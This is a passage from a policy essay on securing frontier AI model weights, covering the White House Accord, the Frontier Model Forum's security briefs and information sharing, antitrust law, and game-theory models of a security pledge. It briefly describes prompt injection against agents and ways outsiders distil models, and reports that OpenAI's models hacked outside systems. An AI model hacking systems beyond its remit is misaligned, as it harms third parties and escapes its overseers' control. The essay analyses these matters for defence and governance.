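Michael's system could matter for the security of model weights even though the Accord doesn't mention them. It is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training), and a theft of weights is surely a breach. If companies use it, officials might learn of thefts that would otherwise stay private. But they would learn only after the theft, and prompt reporting doesn't require companies to have good security.

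The Force's leaders have also made the strongest statement so far about consequences. They told companies that late notification, poor corrective action and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but did not name a penalty. According to a White House account, the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

The Accord set no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. SpaceX now appears on the list in place of xAI, which became part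 of SpaceX in February 2026.

An outsider could partly check these commitments, for example by confirming whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. This makes the December list more concrete than anything in the 2023 texts. The list is less specific about the level of security required. The standards due in January are internal, so six companies could each write a different minimum and all meet the deadline. The auditors will be in place a month before the standards they might use, and the list sets no date for them to finish.

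In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation drafted the principles after a meeting between King Charles III and industry figures in Scotland. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes their theme as a "human-centred approach" to AI.

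### Can the companies police themselves?

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He argued to reporters, in part, that frontier models are very complex and hard for an outsider to understand. This argument has some merit for weight security too, because the people who know where every copy of a model is stored, and which researchers really need it, work for the developer.

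Defenders can also point out that the six companies went from a one-page text to dated commitments in about nine weeks, while Congress remained at an impasse. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier House report on AI. A security standard written into law in 2024 might be just as outdated by now, given how cheap skilled attacks have since become. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute describes the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

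Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and denied that safety and innovation conflict at all. He said that safety "is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That may be true of a product whose failures customers can see, but it is harder to believe about model weights, because customers can't see how well a developer guards them. The delay that worries Brundage is also the kind of conflict Huang denies.

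Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that the Accord leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Accord's wording supports his argument, both on the auditor's task and on the internal standards due in January. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers into unsafe decisions. Pascal's objection is more basic than Wheeler's, because developers would still gain from falling short of their commitments even if the wording were better.

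Critics gained new evidence on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Accord's second layer is an internal team with the power to get problems fixed, but staff at OpenAI, a signatory, had apparently raised a problem without getting it fixed. One case doesn't prove that internal teams are useless, and the outside auditor and the board committee exist partly to catch such failures. But Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments. When Trump listed the agencies that would go after bad actors, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public about their own conduct.

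The critics have the stronger case on weight security for now, because the Accord's four layers include no weight security requirement for the companies to police. Two signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, called the Accord "a start". The companies have agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), and they could add a minimum for weight security at any of those meetings without waiting for Congress. Four of the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) already discuss security in the Frontier Model Forum.

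## The Frontier Model Forum's security work

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, within a week of promising the White House that they would set up or join a body for shared standards. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. If frontier developers have agreed on a security minimum among themselves, the Forum is the most likely place to find it.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit registered under the section of US tax law that covers trade associations. According to its *Our mission* page, member companies' fees fund it, and a board of their representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. It does not lobby. In an earlier version of the page, the Forum promised a global advisory board with leaders from across the AI field, but the only overseers mentioned in the September 2026 version are representatives of the companies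 that a security minimum would bind.

For membership purposes, the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company can be some way behind the leaders and still qualify. In June 2026 the Forum still had only six members. Nvidia and xAI, which later signed the White House Accord, were not members, nor was Mistral or any Chinese developer.

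### What a company must do to join

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the entry criteria. An applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside safety research, take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

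None of these criteria concerns model weights, so a developer could meet all of them while letting researchers keep copies of its best model on their laptops. The criteria also don't provide for later checks on members or set out grounds for expelling one.

The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have expelled any member so far. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee, listed six members in June 2026, the four founders and the two companies that joined later. The Forum's *Publications* page, which also lists its news, includes no warning to a member. The Forum could have warned a member privately, but then the other developers' customers and the public would not learn from the warning that the company had fallen short.

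### The 2024 brief on security practices

The Frontier Model Forum's main document on protecting models from theft is *Foundational Security Practices*, a short brief from July 2024. It recommends that developers encrypt stored weights, including backups, with a strong method such as AES-256. It also recommends requiring two or more administrators for critical tasks, so that one bribed or careless employee can't do great damage alone. Developers should also log what staff do, watch for unusual behaviour and give people only the access their work requires. Much of this overlaps with RAND's lists for SL1 to SL3.

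Other recommendations leave more to the developer. The Forum lists simulated attacks and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) among several "options" for finding weaknesses. It recommends building minimum baselines on existing standards, such as the CIS Critical Security Controls (a general-purpose checklist). But it doesn't set a baseline itself or specify which attackers the measures should stop. It also says the recommendations "may not apply to all firms in all situations", and a member could skip half of them without breaking a commitment.

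The Forum called this brief the first in a series and planned to cover practices unique to frontier models in more depth. It has since published many more briefs, several on biological risks, but judging by their titles, none is mainly about protecting weights.

### How a report would travel between members

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information with each other, which the Forum announced in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

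- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak that works or a way to poison training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or tamper with it. Members can share who is attacking, how, and what traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

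Suppose a member discovers that intruders have reached its research servers through a cloud supplier. This is a threat under the agreement, so the member's security team can share the intruders' network addresses and methods through the Forum's confidential channel. A second member can then search its own logs for those addresses and close the same gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses for information shared this way, all for safety or security. The second member therefore may not use the information to win over the first member's customers.

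The first member could also decide to tell nobody. The Forum has not published any deadline for sharing, or any duty for recipients to act on a report. It also has not explained whether every member gets every report or whether recipients learn who sent it. It acknowledges in the May brief that sharing depends heavily on trust, and that companies will hold back if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. A developer whose weights have just been stolen would have reason to fear all three.

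Members do use the channel. Even before the agreement, the Forum arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was about to publish. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The May brief credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" but doesn't describe any, so it is hard to tell how much difference the sharing has made. The Forum also plans to try sharing with frontier developers that are not members.

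Most of the public examples concern misuse of models rather than theft, but that may be changing. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet announced in April that they plan to use the Forum to share information about industrial espionage linked to China.

This kind of information sharing makes every member harder to steal from, and it may be the Forum's most useful security work. But members share information about attackers, not about the state of their own defences. A company could report every intrusion it detects without its rivals learning that its model weights are badly protected.

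### The briefs of 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, from February, describes ways outsiders distil a model without permission. One is to ask the model to grade some answers and explain its grading in full, which reveals how it reasons. The Forum notes that honest users also use all of these methods, which makes copying hard to detect. The Forum says the paper is meant to raise awareness, and it makes no specific recommendations to members.

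Most of the May brief is about separating three activities: sharing information, formally reporting an incident to an authority, and responding to the incident. The Forum wants companies to share near-misses through voluntary channels, and wants only clearly defined incidents to trigger a formal report. It also warns against rules that would require companies to report to a regulator anything they share with each other. This concern is reasonable because such rules would discourage sharing, but they would also inconvenience the Forum's members, who would have to do the reporting. In the brief, the Forum mainly asks companies to prepare, for example by naming the people who will respond to an incident and building on their existing procedures.

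The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) is about AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by reading email or running code. Much of it describes what "some developers" already do. The main danger it covers is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. One proposed defence is never to let an agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out.

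The same rule would help protect model weights, although this brief isn't about them. Developers now use agents for much of their own research, and the Forum notes that agents inside a company can be insider threats. An agent that could read the stored weights, browse the web and upload files would be a promising target for a thief.

The Forum can also produce a common scale. In November it proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, modelled on the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating covers how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The Forum has no equivalent for the security of model weights, although RAND published a usable scale in 2024.

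### Consensus first, standards later

Members have agreed on a list of sensible practices and a way to warn each other, but not on a level of protection that each must reach, so this work does not amount to a shared security minimum.

The Forum's defenders could reply that it has to start by documenting what companies already agree on. A standard that engineers at the leading companies think unworkable would probably fail, and RAND's experts disagreed about fundamentals above SL3. Documenting agreement shows where a standard is already possible and gives official standards bodies something to build on. Meserole told Congress that the Forum contributes to those bodies' work. He also argued that many of the important controls for frontier AI are ordinary ones, such as access controls and penetration testing. If so, a modest list would be very useful if every company followed it.

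The obvious criticism of a consensus document is that it records what members already do. The Forum based its 2024 brief on members' published material and talks with their security experts, and described it as a baseline understanding of how firms "currently approach" security. A company that helped write such a document is unlikely to have to change much to follow it. Forum members score higher than other developers in audits of what companies disclose, but they may have been more careful before they joined.

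A standard based on existing practice can still be demanding if it follows the most careful developer. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, took this approach to the safeguards that stop models from helping with attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. FAR.AI also tested four models. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. Google has belonged to the Forum since it began, but years of shared membership had not brought Gemini's safeguards up to the level of Claude's or GPT's. Gemini 3.1 was already out at the start of the year, so its age may explain part of the gap. The Forum could build a minimum for weight security in the same way, by collecting the best protections that any member has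 shown to be workable and asking the rest to match them.

The argument that the Forum should build consensus before setting a minimum was stronger in 2024 than it is now. More than two years after the first brief, the Forum has announced neither a minimum for securing model weights nor a date for one.

Three of the Forum's founders are planning a separate standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it, without government oversight, by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The body would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the business because the law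 requires most of them to join. The new body's enforcement powers are still undefined, and the reported plans don't mention model weights.

### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by whether they do competition more harm than good, a test called the "rule of reason". The law has no general exception for agreements meant to promote safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society had argued that cut-price work would lead to dangerous buildings.

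An agreement to encrypt weights, or to require two administrators for critical tasks, should carry little antitrust risk, because the companies could still compete on price, quality and speed. An agreement not to release new models before reaching SL4 would be riskier, since it could keep products off the market. The basic case for a shared minimum is that all developers accept the same slowdown, but antitrust law is meant to prevent such agreements among rivals.

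AI companies have already faced an antitrust suit over alleged coordination. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that paying subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026. The subscribers claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, largely through public statements on a single day, and so made subscriptions less valuable. The suit is about the pace of development, not weight security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed the slowdown and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work.

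Most specialists seem closer to Altman on this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about a harder case, in which rivals agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a special exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Two suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it expects to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Forum could draft a minimum for weight security and ask for such a letter, but it has not announced any request. A minimum should therefore be worded carefully, but antitrust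 law is a weak reason not to have one.

Companies have firmer legal protection when they exchange information about attacks than when they agree on security standards. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies do not violate antitrust law by sharing signs of a cyberattack, or ways to defend against it, for a security purpose. The act was set to expire in September 2025 and then came to depend on temporary renewals. It plainly covers an intruder's network address. It less clearly covers a jailbreak or a model's worrying chemistry capabilities, which may be why the Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what they could share. In June 2026, Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to tell each other, especially about distillation. Even permissive guidance would protect members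 only when they warn one another, and they would still need separate legal assurance to agree on how well each must guard its weights.

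## Two game-theory readings of a security pledge

Suppose two developers have promised each other to meet the same security minimum. Each can keep the promise or defect by quietly falling short of it, and each developer's outcome depends on both choices. Game theory is the study of such choices, and two of its standard games fit a security pledge.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by cheating on the pledge whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating. Trust doesn't help, because a developer gains by cheating even when it is certain its rival will comply. The developers need a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating.

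In an assurance game, a developer wants to comply if it expects its rival to comply, and to defect if it expects its rival to defect. Economists also call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Joint compliance and joint defection are both equilibria, meaning neither developer gains by switching alone. Here the developers mainly need trustworthy information about each other.

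### Who has applied each reading to AI

Most people who have applied these games to AI focused on the overall pace of development. Their arguments partly apply to weight security, because security slows a developer down.

The popular reading is the prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, and acknowledged that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a classic prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already applied similar reasoning to security. In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, he argues that security measures that slow a company by 10 percent may put it at a disadvantage against competitors,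 even though the United States would be better off if every company accepted them.

Others think the danger of the technology changes the game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When it is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of losing control of an AI passes 10 percent, for someone who thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good.

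*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about states and calls the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma". *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the dilemma as the view of people who favour racing, then disputes it, arguing that racing also endangers the racer and makes opponents more likely to race.

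Company leaders' public statements don't settle which reading is right. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause that all his competitors were sure to join, and he replied "I think so." That sounds like a player in an assurance game. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer such a pause but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. His preference fits either game, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

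*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. A security minimum has features of both games, because protecting weights is a safe practice that also slows a developer in a capability race.

### The airline that screens its bags

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) offers a closer comparison from the economics of security. It examines when an airline would choose to pay for screening its passengers' luggage. An airline that screens every bag it checks in can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and was transferred in Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

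In their numerical example, a bomb costs an airline 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance of a bomb exploding on its own plane and a 10 percent chance of passing one to the other airline. Screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200 and is worth paying for. If the other doesn't, it saves only 180, because a transferred bomb might have destroyed the plane anyway. So either both airlines screen or neither does, although each expects to lose 185 if both screen and 280 if neither does.

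Which game the airlines play depends on the cost of screening. If it is below 180, each airline will screen regardless of what the other does. Between 180 and 200 they play an assurance game, and between 200 and 280 a prisoner's dilemma. A small increase in the cost can therefore change the kind of agreement they need.

AI developers are connected differently, because one developer's carelessness doesn't make another's weights easier to steal. But both may suffer from what a thief does with the stolen model. For example, criminals might use it in an attack that turns the public against the whole industry.

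### Two developers and one minimum

The following example illustrates that situation with made-up numbers. Two identical developers have each promised to meet a security minimum, and each decides whether to comply without seeing the other's choice.

- Meeting the minimum costs 3, mostly in lost time.
- A developer that complies is safe from theft. One that defects has a 0.4 chance of losing its weights.
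- If any theft happens, both developers lose 5 through the misuse of the stolen model. A second theft adds nothing to this loss.
- A robbed developer also loses a further amount, P.
- A developer that defects while its rival complies gains 2 by moving faster, and its rival loses 2.

If both comply, each gets −3. A developer that defects alone gains 2 but has a 0.4 chance of losing P + 5, so its expected payoff is 2 − 0.4(P + 5), or −0.4P. Its compliant rival pays 3 for security, loses 2 to the competition and has an expected loss of another 2 from misuse of the stolen model, for a total of −7. If both defect, neither gets ahead, and the chance of at least one theft is 0.64, so each developer's expected payoff is −0.4P − 3.2.

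The results depend on P, the private cost of a theft to its victim:

| One developer's expected result | P = 5 | P = 8 | P = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| It defects, rival complies | −2 | −3.2 | −4 |
| It complies, rival defects | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Both defect | −5.2 | −6.4 | −7.2 |
| Kind of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Compliance always best |

If the rival complies, a developer does better by complying when 0.4P is more than 3, or P is above 7.5. If the rival defects, 0.4P must be more than 3.8, or P above 9.5. So the developers face a prisoner's dilemma if P is below 7.5 and an assurance game if P is between 7.5 and 9.5. Above 9.5, each would meet the minimum without a pledge.

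At P = 8, a developer's best choice depends on the probability q it assigns to its rival complying. Its expected payoff is −7 + 4q if it complies and −6.4 + 3.2q if it defects. These are equal at q = 0.75, so it should comply only if it is at least 75 percent confident that its rival will too. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets q at 0.5, should defect.

The assurance game exists here because the second theft does no further shared harm. Complying cuts the chance of any theft from 40 percent to zero if the rival is secure, but only from 64 to 40 percent if the rival is careless, so a developer with a careless rival gets less for the same money. Kunreuther and Heal likewise assume that a second bomb does no further harm. The assumption is reasonable for two models of near-equal ability, since a criminal with one has little use for the other, but less so if the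 models go to different criminals. If each theft did the full shared harm, the range from 7.5 to 9.5 would disappear, and the developers would either face a dilemma or comply anyway.

If thieves choose their targets, the assurance game would cover a wider range of P. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a visible burglar alarm sends burglars to houses without one, which gives the neighbours more reason to buy alarms. Suppose that when only one developer complies, the chance of theft from the other rises to 0.6. The assurance game then covers every P from about 3.3 to 12. Being the only careless developer becomes riskier, but a careful one also gets less protection from the shared harm, because thieves turn to its rival. This works only if thieves can tell which developer is well protected.

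### What a theft costs its victim

The value of P in reality depends on several things that companies and governments can change.

One is liability, because a developer has little financial reason to care about the strangers a stolen model harms unless a court can make it compensate them. In the example, making a robbed developer compensate its rival for the shared loss would have the same effect as raising P by 5, enough to turn the dilemma at P = 5 into a game in which both comply. But a victim would have to prove which stolen model caused the harm. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bag. An attack planned with an AI model may leave much less to trace. Liability also can't cost a company more than it can pay. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that companies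 may therefore give the worst disasters too little weight.

Lost trade secrets raise P most when the thief is a competitor or passes the model to one. A criminal gang that only wants to run the model does less damage to the developer's business. The loss also shrinks as the model ages, and it is small if the developer was about to release something better.

A theft damages a developer's reputation only if people hear about it. If a developer would lose 12 from a public theft and nothing from a secret one, and a third of thefts stay secret, then P is 8. Rules that force companies to disclose thefts would therefore raise P even without a fine. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that, in product safety, customers can punish a careless company only if they can find out it was careless.

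Reducing the cost of meeting the minimum would also help. If better tools cut that cost from 3 to 2, the two thresholds would fall from 7.5 and 9.5 to 5 and 7, and the developers would have more reason to comply even though a theft would do no more damage than before.

### Penalties and information

At P = 5, a developer gains 1 by defecting against a compliant rival. If every defection is penalized, a penalty of more than 1 outweighs that gain and turns the dilemma into an assurance game, and a penalty of more than 1.8 makes complying best whatever the rival does. If the developers catch only one defection in ten, the penalties must be ten times as large (more than 10 and more than 18) to have the same effect. Developers therefore need a way to check compliance as much in a dilemma as in an assurance game.

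*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models companies that can choose to join a binding safety agreement. In the model, voluntary commitments led to good outcomes for society when other companies or an institution punished those that broke them. The pledges AI developers have made so far specify no such punishment.

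The companies do have ways to punish each other. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines that screen bags could refuse transfers from airlines that don't. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could similarly stop sending threat reports to a member that neglects its security. But that member would be easier to steal from, and a theft would harm everyone.

In an assurance game, the developers would not need penalties if each had good reason to believe that the other complied. A signature is weak evidence of compliance, because even a developer that plans to defect wants its rival to comply and so has a reason to sign. At P = 8, such a developer can expect −3.2 if its rival complies and −6.4 if its rival defects. Steps that are hard to fake, such as giving a shared auditor access to the servers, are better evidence.

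Hidden compliance also weakens trust between developers that both mean well. Suppose one developer thinks its rival is 90 percent likely to intend to comply, but that a rival with good intentions has a 20 percent chance of falling short by accident, perhaps because it forgot about a copy of the weights. The developer is then only 72 percent confident that its rival complies, just under the 75 percent it needs, so it defects. Askell and colleagues list accidental defection and unclear agreements among the complications that simple models leave out. Both are likely when the pledge requires something like "an appropriately secure environment".

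Each developer also has to consider what the other believes. A developer that is 80 percent confident its rival will comply would comply too. But if it learns that the rival is only 70 percent confident in it, it should expect the rival to defect, and so defect too. Both therefore need to see the evidence and know that the other has seen it, which a private assurance to one side cannot achieve.

Askell and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, describe how trust can spiral upwards or downwards as each company responds to the other. They recommend increasing openness in small steps, so that a company gains little by cheating on any one of them. Two developers could start by letting an auditor confirm that neither keeps model weights on laptops, then move on to harder checks once both have passed.

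But faster information can also make cooperation harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each firm would prefer to stop second, and quick detection reduces what it loses by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can therefore first remove the equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only when detection becomes fast enough. Stopping is permanent in that model, whereas most security measures can be reversed, but developers could get stuck in the same way if each waited for the other to tighten its security first.

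Penalties are the safer choice because nobody knows for certain which game the developers are playing. Askell and colleagues observe that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but not vice versa. The argument for starting with information is that it may be enough by itself, and penalties depend on it anyway.

### When the developers meet again

Developers compete and make security choices year after year, so each can make its future conduct depend on what the others have done. This can sustain compliance even in a prisoner's dilemma.

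This example again uses P = 5 and assumes that each developer complies until it learns that the other has defected, then defects for good. A developer that cheats gains 1 in the first year. Once its rival finds out and stops complying, it loses 2.2 in every later year, the difference between −3 and −5.2. The developer therefore does better by complying if it values next year's result at more than about 31 percent of this year's.

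Secrecy makes cheating more attractive. If the rival needs two years to find out, the developer will keep the pledge only if it values each year at 56 percent or more of the year before. If the rival needs three years, the figure is 68 percent. If the rival never finds out, no amount of patience is enough to prevent cheating. A cut in security can stay hidden for a very long time, whereas customers could see a slower product release.

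Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied such delays in a model of two AI firms that each choose how fast to develop. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed g on a scale where the firms' top speed is 1. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Staying at the safe pace can be an equilibrium only if the hazard of racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is an equilibrium only if the hazard is at most (1 − g)α. Between those values both equilibria are possible, much as both compliance and defection are in the worked example when P is between 7.5 and 9.5.

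Fudenberg and Koh then assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. In the middle range, when the hazard also has a low enough ceiling, the firms can sustain restraint only if that delay is short enough. With a longer delay, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead that its rival can't erase after discovering it. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. The same argument is a reason to prefer an auditor who checks security all year to one who visits every two years.

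The prospect of a decisive lead is a separate problem, because a developer that expects to be far ahead by next year has little to fear from its rival's response. If it thinks there is an even chance that the competition will end within a year, and otherwise cares about next year as much as this one, it values next year half as much as this year. That is enough to deter cheating that would be discovered after one year, but not cheating that would be discovered after two. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that very rapid progress could make responsible development more like a game played once. That concern has grown as AI has taken over more of AI research.

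Retaliation is also an awkward way to protect weights. A developer that punishes a careless rival by cutting its own security makes theft more likely and leaves the public worse off. It may not be able to carry out the threat in full. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk*, an account of the work on interdependent security, points out that nobody has a reason to dismantle a sprinkler system once it covers the whole building. A developer would similarly keep a shielded data centre it had already paid for, but it could quickly lift the restrictions that slow its researchers. So the parts of a minimum that are expensive to build but cheap to run may last longest after trust breaks down.

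A less drastic response would be to relax one restriction at a time and restore it when the rival improves. Askell and colleagues cite research on repeated games in which players benefit from some forgiveness, because it stops a mistake or misunderstanding from setting off endless retaliation. Forgiveness would be particularly useful here, since even a careful developer can have a security gap it hasn't noticed.

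### Nobody has measured the payoffs

All the numbers in the worked example are invented. No published study has measured what a frontier developer would lose from a theft, how much speed it would gain by neglecting security, or how likely a given level of protection is to fail. The companies may not know either. Their choices depend on their estimates of these values, and executives in the same company could disagree.

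Small changes in the numbers can change the game. If cheaper AI-driven attacks raised the chance of theft from 0.4 to 0.5, and the minimum still stopped all of these attacks, the two thresholds would fall to 5 and 7.5. A developer with P = 8 would then comply whatever its rival did. If the new attacks got past the minimum as well, compliance would reduce the chance of theft by less, and the thresholds could rise. *Against racing to AGI* warns against putting much weight on anything but the order of the payoffs. That warning applies here too, and a figure such as 75 percent confidence depends on much more than the order.

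A third possible game is a deadlock, in which both players prefer joint defection and so have no reason to want an agreement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from such a game: two players who always choose the unsafe option earn more in each round than two who always choose the safe one. The accumulated risk can turn this game into a dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Joint safety is therefore better only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. A developer that thought theft unlikely and security very expensive could see a security pledge as a deadlock and sign it only for the publicity.

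Real developers also differ. Suppose one has a P of 6 and the other a P of 9. The first is in a dilemma and defects. The second would comply if the first did, but because the first defects, it does better by defecting too. The developer with less to lose therefore determines the outcome for both. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extend their analysis to players who differ and show when a change by some can lead the rest to change too. With six or more developers, each choosing among several levels of security, there are many more possible outcomes.

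The two readings predict different behaviour. In a one-off dilemma, a developer falls short of the pledge even when it has solid evidence that its rivals comply, whereas in an assurance game it falls short only when it doubts them, and good evidence should bring it back into compliance. Promises that depend on what rivals do fit an assurance game, though they would also make sense in a repeated dilemma. To tell the readings apart, outsiders would need to know both how well a developer protects its weights and what it believed about its rivals at the time.

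## Why a shared minimum tends to settle low

A security pledge between two developers fails when one falls short of it, but a pledge among six or more can also fail because the agreed minimum is so low that meeting it changes little. Two mechanisms push a minimum down, and people often confuse them because "weakest link" describes both. First, the developer least willing to accept a strict rule can hold everyone else to a weaker one during negotiations. Second, a thief who wants any good model can target the developer that guards its weights worst.

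The developer most reluctant to accept a strict minimum is not necessarily the one with the weakest security. A company with excellent defences might refuse because it doesn't want auditors on its servers, while a company with poor defences might sign whatever is proposed. Leaving the reluctant company out of the agreement solves the negotiating problem, but it doesn't make a poorly protected model more secure.

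### The least willing developer

A minimum that needs everyone's consent can be no stricter than the least willing developer accepts. Suppose six developers all meet SL2 and are considering a move to SL3. The move is worth 10 to each. It costs five of them 6 each, but the sixth 12 because its systems are older. Together they would gain 60 and pay 42. But the sixth would lose 2, so it refuses, and the minimum stays at SL2.

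The other five could persuade the sixth to agree by each giving it help worth 0.5, perhaps by lending engineers or sharing software. The sixth would then come out slightly ahead, and the others would still gain 3.5 each. But a developer that expects help has a reason to exaggerate its costs. *LLMs as trusted mediators*, a forum post about AI companies negotiating a pause, describes a similar problem in which a company that admits it could accept pausing for six months gives its rival an advantage. If every company conceals how much it would accept, they may settle on a lower minimum than all of them would have agreed to. They may also agree on wording vague enough that each can keep its existing security.

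### The least protected developer

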